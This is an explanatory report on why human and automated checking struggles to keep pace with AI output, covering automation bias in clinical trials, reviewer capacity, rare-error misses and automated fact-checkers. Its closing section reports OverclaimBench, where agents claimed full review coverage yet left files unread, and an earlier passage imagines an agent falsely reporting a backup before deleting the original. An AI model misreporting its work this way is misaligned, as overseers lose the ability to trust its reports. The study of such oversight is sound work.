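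Judging by the second figure, most of the shared errors would probably have happened without automation bias, because a misleading case can mislead a doctor and a model in the same way. Seeing the suggestion might have added the remaining 17 points. This estimate is very uncertain because the study had so few doctors. The odds of agreeing with the wrong suggestion were 2.08 times as high when it was visible, but the 95% confidence interval, from 0.89 to 5.19, includes no effect. The cases were deliberately difficult, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%.

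### How the answer looks

The way a model presents a wrong answer seems to affect how many people accept it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The researchers left the model's own errors in place, which makes this trial more realistic than those with planted mistakes.

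When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a short answer repeated the error 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning repeated it 30% of the time, and those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did so 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

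Radiologists were also most accurate overall with step-by-step reasoning, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The figures for wrong answers are less reliable. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so the list may have looked worse partly because of which cases GPT-4 got wrong in that format. The percentages also don't account for radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided.

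GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those it was helping. Reviewers who accept wrong answers also reject right ones, and in this trial the errors they corrected did not make up for the right answers they rejected.

Citations can also make a wrong answer persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from an assistant called CORA. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians had to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

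In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

These physicians compared a claim with its source, as a careful reviewer should. But the assistant had chosen the source, and a passage can appear to support an answer that the wider evidence contradicts. The experiment doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because the researchers did not assign convincing and unconvincing citations at random. A physician who was already unsure may have been more likely to see support in the text.

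Some trials report far lower rates of harm from wrong advice, often because they use a different denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists harmfully adopted an image model's wrong answer in 12 observations. That is 0.2% of all observations, including the many in which the model was right and could not have misled anyone. Calculated the same way, the 17 correct answers that physicians abandoned in favour of CORA's were 2.3% of their 736 decisions. The pathologists still did better, but by much less than comparing 0.2% with 15 in 23 would suggest.

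Warnings can reduce the effect of a model's errors on the people checking its output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, a far higher rate than a doctor would normally meet. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating that combined the judgements of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Every participant had access to the same wrong advice, so the trial measures the value of the warnings but not the full size of automation bias. It also can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the case-by-case ratings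 caused the improvement.

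## Why can human review not grow with the output?

A model that has written one report can write a hundred more at little extra cost, but a person needs about as long to check the hundredth as the first. Review also needs qualified people and has to finish before someone acts on the claim, and reviewers' attention fades when there are few errors to find. These limits need separate treatment because a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

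### Time per claim

Suppose a report makes 200 factual claims, and a reviewer takes 15 minutes to find the source for each one, read the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Checking the whole report takes 50 hours. The 15 minutes is an assumption. Confirming that a book exists is much quicker, and tracing a figure through a company's accounts can be slower. But even at three minutes a claim, checking the report takes ten hours.

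Checking time also limits how much time a model can save. If a task takes *H* minutes by hand, and the user spends *P* minutes instructing the model, *L* minutes waiting and *V* minutes checking, the maximum speedup is *H*/(*P* + *L* + *V*), however good the model is (Lijo, 2026, *Counting the Bandages*). OpenAI announced that frontier models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo calculates that the maximum speedup for GPT-5 is 3.6 times if an expert reviews every output. The GDPval paper estimated a speedup of between 1.12 and 1.39 times, including the time needed to redo work that fails.

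A more accurate model should need less checking, but the saving is smaller than one might expect. In Lijo's model of a sensible reviewer, a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer who looks for the error takes *κ* minutes on average to find it. It costs *R* minutes to fix at that point, or *c* minutes if it gets out. After *V* minutes of looking, the chance of still not having found it is e^(−*V*/*κ*). Another minute is worth spending as long as it prevents more than a minute of expected damage, so the best time to stop is

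*V* = *κ* ln[*q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ*].

If *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 100 hours, the reviewer should spend about 24 minutes on a draft when one draft in ten contains an error, 12 minutes when one in a hundred does, and 1 minute when one in a thousand does. Reducing the error rate tenfold, from one draft in ten to one in a hundred, therefore only halves the checking time per draft.

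The same share of drafts, *κ*/(*c* − *R*) or 0.08%, goes out with an error in all three cases. As the model improves, the reviewer checks less, so the work gets faster but no more accurate until the model is good enough to leave unchecked. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, including that the reviewer knows *q*. Lijo finds that the logarithmic rule fails if errors turn up in a different pattern over time.

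### Checking only a sample

A reviewer who doesn't have 50 hours to check all 200 of the report's claims might check one in ten. If three of the claims are fabrications, each has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample. The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and the chance of finding all three is about one in a thousand.

That figure assumes the reviewer recognises every fabrication in the sample. If the reviewer misses 30% of them, which is near the low end for the specialists in the *DeepFact* experiment, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 20%. To have a 90% chance, even a reviewer who missed none would have to check more than half the report, which takes about 27 hours.

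Sampling is much better for estimating how often a generator fabricates than for removing fabrications from a document. A sample of a tenth of the claims in a hundred such reports would contain about 30 fabrications, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate, but the other 270 would still be in the reports.

### Code that nobody could have read

Software has some of the largest gaps between how fast models write and how fast people can read. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described porting Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. If the new version was about as long as the old one, reading every line once in that time would have required reading about 34 lines a minute, 24 hours a day.

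Ordinary changes take up a lot of human time too. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the average change at Google needs about 60 minutes of active work between going out for review and being ready to submit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 changes a week. If each needed as much human work as the average change at Google, they would occupy more than 30 people full time. AI-written code may also need slightly more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code.

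### The supply of reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026 it had roughly reached the goal. Since early 2025, pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 but reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

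The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before, only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading, but judging by comments, thorough review grew little faster than the number of reviewers. Automated AI review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

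The share of the company's pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to be among them. This is evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, although He and colleagues note that such measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for fairly popular public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They found no recorded review for 61%. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human ones.

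But projects differ greatly in how much they review anything. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, at least one person reviewed about 30% of the pull requests from each group. About a quarter of the human reviewers' comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's work, so counting every human comment as checking would overstate how much people checked.

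Institutions can sometimes recruit reviewers quickly. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The list of reviewers more than doubled in the same period, after the conference introduced a reciprocal-reviewing requirement, so there were fewer papers per reviewer. The requirement didn't cover area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number grew by only 31.9%, and the papers per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. These figures don't show how much of the growth in submissions came from AI, but they suggest that a rule can produce more reviewers within a year but not more people with the experience to settle disagreements between them.

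### Decisions that cannot wait

Adding reviewers can shorten the queue, but it can't make each check faster. However many reviewers Air Canada had hired for its chatbot, none could have looked up the bereavement policy in the seconds before a customer expected a reply, so the airline would have had to delay the answer or send it unchecked. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that companies often adopt these tools for their speed, so full human review would remove the reason for using them.

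Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can be too late, because each step builds on the last. If an agent falsely reports that a file is backed up and then deletes the original, a reviewer who reads the log an hour later can only establish what went wrong. Developers often stop agents early for this reason. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This gives the person time to act, but the agent can then work only as fast as someone can attend to it.

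Queues make the delay longer. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025. The median time from a pull request opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones.

### Attention and rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this with laboratory volunteers in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. In one artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% made misses four times as common, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The effect appears even when people can look at each image for as long as they like.

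Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. That pace kept cancers to about 1% of the cases the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

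The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the doctors should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real. To change only prevalence, the researchers would have had to either fill a clinic with cancer cases, which the doctors would have noticed, or have the doctors read thousands of normal images in a laboratory.

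Rare kinds of target are especially easy to miss. In Mitroff and Biggs's study *The ultra-rare-item effect*, people playing a game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often finds invented references might therefore still overlook an invented quotation if invented quotations are rare.

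Researchers don't fully agree on the cause. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* attributes much of the effect to a change in standards, with people demanding stronger evidence before they report something they seldom see. This also explains why false alarms tend to fall as misses rise. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses disappear when people can correct their last response, as someone reviewing a report usually can, so some laboratory misses are probably hasty button presses.

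Of these experiments, *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is the closest to checking text. In a simulated office job, participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this the "prevalence paradox", in which people become worse at catching the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them.

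A better generator, like a better filter, could lead reviewers to miss a larger share of the remaining fabrications. Suppose that fabrications fall from 100 in every 1,000 claims to 10, and that the reviewer's miss rate rises from 12% to 30%, the two rates from the mammography study. The number that get past the reviewer falls from 12 to 3, a fourfold improvement, although the generator has improved tenfold. The better generator is still clearly preferable, but the reviewer must read the same 1,000 claims to catch 7 fabrications instead of 88.

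It is unclear how far this applies to citations. A reviewer who looks up every reference in a catalogue is following a procedure, so they should be less affected than one who reads the text waiting for something to seem wrong.

Code reviewers seem to relax with experience. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved 27.9% of agents' pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of people's pull requests fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They think habit is the better explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less.

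### Making review cheaper

Better tools could let people check much faster, and there is good evidence that this helps. Jarmak describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking took less effort. The specialists in *DeepFact* became far more accurate once an agent showed them evidence for each claim. In Lijo's model, easier checking is also one of the few changes that both saves time and lets fewer errors through. If one draft in a hundred contained an error and evidence beside the text cut the average search from 5 minutes to 1, the best checking time would fall from 12 minutes to 4, and a fifth as many errors would escape.

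Placing evidence beside each claim speeds up human review, but only once. If it cut review time from 15 minutes to 3, a fivefold increase in output would use up the whole saving. The reviewer also has to trust whoever selected the evidence. In the CORA trial, dermatologists often gave up correct answers when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

Other designs make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own judgement first. Jarmak also describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, with 199 participants, in which such designs reduced reliance on wrong answers but didn't eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective versions least. These designs make reviewers more attentive, but they also add time to each decision, so a reviewer can check fewer answers in the same time.

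Planting known errors can keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and afterwards showed the students where it was. When there were two possible target letters, the extra displays mainly helped students find the letter they had been shown in those displays. Planting invented book titles would presumably help reviewers find other invented books, but do little to help them notice when a real book doesn't support the claim.

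Using several reviewers for each claim is expensive and doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals labelling images missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one, and combining several people's answers didn't help. If five people each independently miss 55% of targets, a majority vote misses 59%.

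*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 82% had used AI for review. The results didn't support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code, though a survey can't show how much worse the load would have been without the tools.

The most promising approach is to send people only the riskiest claims. Some software projects seem to do this informally. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which having software pass selected cases to a person detected about 15% more misbehaviour by AI agents than spreading human attention over every case.

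Having people review only the cases that software selects saves more or less work depending on how well the software selects them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems with almost equal accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its cases and the other needed them to review 39.2%.

If 1% of a million claims are fabrications, a filter that flags 80% of the fabrications and 1% of the true claims sends people 8,000 fabrications and 9,900 true claims. They have less than 2% of the original volume to check, and nearly half of the claims they see are now false, which should help them stay attentive. At 15 minutes per claim, the checking still takes 4,475 hours, and ten times the output would take ten times as long. The other 2,000 fabrications never reach a person, so the filter is already the final check on those claims.

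## How well can software check claims about sources and facts?

Automated fact-checkers mostly work as a careful reviewer would. They break a text into separate claims, search for evidence on each one and check the claim against that evidence.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a model writes about Deloitte's report for the Australian government and includes the sentence "The firm delivered it in July 2025 and later refunded the full fee of A$440,000." Deloitte agreed to refund only part of the fee, so the sentence is partly false.

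The checker starts by splitting the sentence into claims that can be true or false on their own: the firm delivered it in July 2025, the fee was A$440,000, and the firm refunded all of it. Splitting helps because models find errors more easily in short pieces of text. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted false statements in reviews of scientific papers and asked models to find them. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect sorting scores 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.56 on single sentences and 0.21 on whole reviews.

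*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used software to extract and check 98,020 claims from the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Two annotators tested the extraction step on 100 such summaries by checking whether each claim appeared in the text, stated only one thing, made sense on its own and concerned the world rather than a source.

Software often breaks such rules. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, compared three programs for extracting claims and chose a small model, Qwen3-4B. By another model's count, only 45% of its claims stated a single thing and 52% made sense on their own. The results also vary from run to run. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore, a fact-checking program from 2024, twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer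 than half of them. If this step drops a claim, later steps can't check it.

Next the checker restores missing context. It replaces "the firm" with Deloitte and "it" with the report for the Australian government, because a search for a firm that refunded a fee could return other firms. The checker also needs to know when the model wrote the sentence. In August 2025, before the errors came out, there was no refund to report. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its checker the date of each answer.

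The checker then searches for evidence, on the web or in a particular document, and picks out the passages that seem relevant. A model compares each claim with those passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or do neither. The checker returns its verdict with the passages attached. In this example, it should accept the date and the fee but reject the claim of a full refund, with a link to a news report about the partial refund.

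Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues inspected 150 cases in which a checker failed to accept a claim that was taken directly from a scientific paper and so had support there. In 83 cases the checker had the right passage but rejected the claim over a small detail, such as an exact count that the passage didn't repeat. In 54 it never retrieved the passage, and in the remaining 13 its output was unreadable.

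When a claim cites a source, a checker can test whether the source exists, whether it says what the model attributes to it, and whether the claim is true. Each test is harder than the one before, and passing one doesn't mean passing the next, since a real article may not make the claim, or may make it and be wrong.

### Does the source exist?

Looking up a title in a catalogue is a deterministic check, one that follows fixed rules or runs a program without using a model's judgement. But references come in many formats and contain ordinary typing errors, so current checkers often use models to read them and compare them with the records.

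*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. The system reads a reference from a PDF and separates the title, authors, link or identifier, journal or conference, and year. It looks for the work among references it has already verified, then on the web and in scholarly databases, and compares each field with the record it finds. A reference counts as fake if any of the five fields doesn't match. The matching rules are strict about titles, more lenient about authors' names, and allow some difference in the journal and year because many papers appear first as preprints.

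To test such tools, Shi and colleagues collected 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references and found 467 in actual manuscripts. GPTZero's detector caught 1,809 of the altered references and 338 of those found in manuscripts, or 72% of each. Shi and colleagues report that their own system did better overall than the commercial and open-source tools they compared it with.

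A miss rate of 28% is high for the easiest of the tests, but many of these fakes were real papers with a wrong author, year or identifier. Detectors presumably do better on works that don't exist at all, and an invented study is much more harmful than a wrong year.

The opposite error is to treat a source as fake because a database doesn't list it. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) describes a checker that puts blog posts, code repositories and forum threads in a separate category, since scholarly databases aren't expected to list them. Its test set includes 807 citations from 647 papers that the ICLR 2026 conference rejected without review for fabricated references. A false alarm in that setting could get an author's paper rejected.

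The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* describes three similar tools that lawyers can now buy. CiteSentinel flags cases and statutes that may not exist. CiteCheck AI checks whether cited cases exist and match their citations. Clearbrief displays the source documents beside the lawyer's text, and its founder, Jackie Schafer, says it can't hallucinate because it only follows rules. A rule-based program can't invent a case, but it can still miss a fake one or flag a real one. The article gives no error rates for the tools, and the companies don't seem to have published any.

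### Does the source say this?

Two partners at a Maryland law firm had to explain to a federal judge why several of their briefs misquoted cases. They said the firm had researched the cases in Westlaw, a legal database, and that an AI system later used to edit the briefs had introduced the errors. The cases were presumably real, so a tool that only checks whether a case exists would have missed the misquotations.

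Software can check a direct quotation by searching the source for the same words. A paraphrase is harder to check because that requires judging whether the source supports it. CiteSentinel's makers are still working on a feature that does this for legal arguments, according to The Daily Record.

*Peerify* tests this kind of judgement with claims that reviewers made about scientific papers, such as that a paper lacks a certain experiment. The checker is given the paper and must decide whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, or doesn't settle the question. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly accepted 90% of claims taken directly from the papers. But no model scored above 38% on 300 claims from real reviews that two people had labelled by hand. A program that answered "partially supported" every time would have scored 36%.

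But the 38% probably makes the checkers look worse than they are. The hand labels agree 90% of the time with labels drawn from the authors' replies to their reviewers, so the replies evidently had a strong influence on the hand labels, and the checkers never saw those replies. Authors can concede a point that their paper doesn't mention. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also had two models label the claims from the papers alone, and a person settled disagreements. On the 175 claims where these labels matched the ones from the replies, the best checker that read the whole paper was still right only 54% of the time.

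The models in that test were small or are now old, but the task is also difficult for newer ones. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tested models on 47 factual errors that reviewers had made about natural-science papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored the mistaken comment lower than a sound one in 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own specialised checker reached 70%, but with only 47 errors in the test, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

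### Is the claim true?

A source can be outdated, disputed or wrong, and many claims cite nothing. A checker therefore has to search beyond any cited source to find out whether a claim is true.

Google's SAFE, from 2024, was an influential early attempt at automated fact-checking. It split an answer into individual facts, rewrote vague references such as "it", and removed facts irrelevant to the question. It then sent a series of queries to Google Search and judged each fact from the short extracts in the results. This works well for a claim that one extract can settle, such as a person's date of birth, but much less well for a claim about the state of a scientific field, because the evidence may be spread across several papers.

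DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built for long research reports, reads whole documents instead. It first reads the entire report to understand what the claim means. It then plans several different searches, retrieves documents and summarises each one. Because a summary can omit the detail needed to judge the claim, it also writes specific questions about the claim and checks each document for answers. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it gives a verdict and its reasons.

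On the 621 test claims in the team's benchmark, DeepFact-Eval was right 83.4% of the time and SAFE 55.9%, a gain of 27.5 percentage points. Accuracy alone hides how differently the checkers fail. The share of false claims that each one accepted follows approximately from its published accuracy, precision and recall:

| Checker | Accuracy | True claims rejected | False claims accepted (estimate) | Cost per claim |
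|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 56% | 59% | 20% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | 1% | 78% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83% | 12% | 25% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76% | 11% | 44% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87% | 8% | 20% | Not given |

The first four checkers all ran on GPT-4.1. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team turned into a checker, accepted almost any claim on the right topic. SAFE rejected most claims, including true ones, because it often found no snippet that showed whether they were true.

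DeepFact-Eval rejects far fewer true claims than SAFE but catches no more false ones. Even with GPT-5, it accepts about one false claim in five, which is a lot for a final check, although many of these were subtle distortions that the researchers had planted.

Checking a report with 200 claims by software would cost about $230, while a person would need 50 hours at 15 minutes a claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten would cut the cost to about $42. By this estimate, grouping also raises the share of false claims accepted from a quarter to more than two-fifths, though Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor. *EAVer* (2026) describes a system that also groups related claims and stores evidence for reuse. The system searches only when its confidence is low, which saves money but relies more on the model's own judgement.

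The benchmark may favour DeepFact-Eval. Specialists settled the final answers partly by weighing the program's verdicts against their own, so some of its mistakes may have become official answers. DeepFact-Eval also did well on two older collections of claims from other teams, agreeing with 84.6% of the answers in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench. After the researchers examined the disagreements and found faults in many of the official answers, they put its accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%. They rechecked just the disagreements, which can only raise a score, so the true figures are probably between the original and revised ones.

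### Trivia, science and news

Software agrees most with people when checking answers to simple questions. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared an automated checker with two human annotators on 1,000 claims from models' answers to questions about general knowledge and common misconceptions. The checker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 5.7%, but the reported recall of 0.914 implies 8.6%. With either rate, the checker agreed with people on more than nine claims in ten.

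Agreement is much lower for scientific claims. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) found that VeriScore agreed with human judgements 69% of the time.

 

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the claims had the same answer, so two checkers could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.27. The annotators also worked mainly from the snippets that VeriScore had retrieved, which should have raised the agreement. In the arts and humanities, the two human annotators barely agreed with each other beyond chance (a kappa of 0.06), so no checker could have matched both.

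Claims about news are also difficult to check. Wilde and colleagues had fact-checking specialists judge about 300 claims from models' answers to political questions, and senior experts settled the disagreements. The specialists agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.39 on a scale similar to kappa. The AI judge had an average F1 of 0.69 across true and false claims. The published averages imply that it rejected about 27% of the claims that the experts accepted, and accepted about 23% of those they rejected.

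Some of those rejections were reasonable. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. For 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

The test claims must also have been harder than usual. When the team ran the judge on about 12,500 answers from four leading models, it labelled between 0.85% and 4.3% of their claims false, so it can't have been rejecting a quarter of the true ones. A checker's error rate therefore means little without a description of the claims it was tested on, and a developer who tests on trivia will learn little about how the checker handles a literature review.

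### When most rejections are wrong

Amatya and colleagues had two of their team label 300 claims, about half of which VeriScore had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

Those percentages would change in ordinary use, because fabrications are usually much rarer than in that sample. If the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, VeriScore missed about 4% of the false claims and rejected about 27% of the true ones. At those rates, with 50 fabrications in every 1,000 claims, it would catch about 48 but also reject about 250 true claims, so only 16% of its rejections would be correct.

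VeriScore rejects so many true claims because it gives the same label to claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which it found no evidence. The share of claims counted as supported also depends on where the checker searches. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, that share fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers.

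*HalluPeer* shows the same problem with naturally occurring errors. Lin and colleagues trained a model on reviews with planted false statements, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 fabrications. The model caught all 20, but it also flagged about 252 of the other 1,141 reviews, a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. About 7% of the 272 reviews it flagged contained a fabrication.

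Some false alarms occurred when reviewers repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper. The detector correctly flagged the claim as unsupported but attributed it to the reviewer instead of the paper.

Whether such a detector is useful depends on what happens to the reviews it flags. If people read them, they have 272 reviews to check instead of 1,161, and they find every known fabrication. If the conference discards them automatically, it loses 252 sound reviews. For automatic rejection, a conference might prefer a more cautious detector that caught 17 of the 20 fabrications and raised only three false alarms. 85% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss three fabrications, and nobody would check the unflagged reviews for them.

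Twenty fabrications are also too few to show that a detector misses almost nothing. A detector that misses 14% of fabrications on average would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

### What a search cannot settle

Better searching would fix many of these errors, but some claims don't have adequate evidence available. An event from this morning may have one report or none, so a true claim about it can look just like an invented one. Models can't make up for the missing evidence by judging the report's style. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested whether models could identify fabricated news passages, and the models flagged the fake ones but also nearly half of the genuine ones. If the decision can wait, checking again a few days later may help.

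The evidence itself can be false. If a checker finds a fabricated article that supports a fabricated claim, it will accept the claim and cite the article as its source.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that checkers should investigate the source as well as the claim. He tested 19 models on 60 fictional scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked each model whether to include the document in a summary for the user. Without help, the models included 62% to 98% of the documents. Adding a fact-check of the content reduced this share for every model, and adding a warning about the source reduced it further. With both, the worst model still included 32%, but most included less than 7%.

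Those results show that models can use good information about a source, but the scenarios were fictional and included the warnings, so they don't show that a checker can find such information itself. Schlichtkrull also recommends searching databases of earlier fact-checks, because false claims often recur. This should work well for popular rumours but badly for a model's fabrications, which may be new.

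A web search usually can't confirm private facts. The court transcriber in Nova Scotia knew that she hadn't certified the father's transcript, but that wouldn't have been on any public web page. A company's checker could search internal records if it had access to them, but it still couldn't confirm a conversation that nobody wrote down.

Other claims remain unsettled even when all the evidence is available. One claim in *NewsBench* was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could agree on what every government had said and still disagree about whether most of them had openly said this. In science, the published literature may be divided on a question or may not address it. DeepFact-Eval can report this, but it can't run the experiment needed to settle the question.

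Current systems handle claims that evidence neither supports nor contradicts in opposite ways. VeriScore rejects a claim unless it finds support. In *NewsBench*, both the experts and the AI judge call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it. That standard is reasonable for disputed political statements but poor for catching fabrications, because there may be no evidence to contradict an invention about an obscure person or a private meeting. VeriScore's rule would catch the invention, but it would also reject every true claim for which it found no support.

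A checker can avoid both errors by returning a third verdict, such as *Peerify*'s "not determined", and leaving the decision to a person. How much work this leaves for people depends on the subject. In Jamshidi's general-knowledge test, 2.6% of the claims were unverifiable. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had reviewers' claims labelled using only the papers, 45% were "not determined".

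## Can software check what an agent says it did, or a proof it wrote?

Deterministic checks can settle many claims about what an agent did and whether a formal proof is valid. Fact-checking software often goes wrong because it can't find the evidence it needs. This is less of a problem with an agent's claims about its own work, because the software that runs the agent can record every command and result. A formal proof contains all of its own evidence, since each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

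### Files the agent never read

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. They planted a few defects in each set of files. Every model could take in all the files at once, so no agent had a technical reason to skip any. The prompt asked the agent to report what its review had covered.

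The researchers' test suite, OverclaimBench, uses the logs to determine which files an agent read. Its software finds the lines that appear in only one file, then searches for them in everything the agent's tools returned. A file counts as read if at least one of these lines turns up, but not if a command merely names the file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews.

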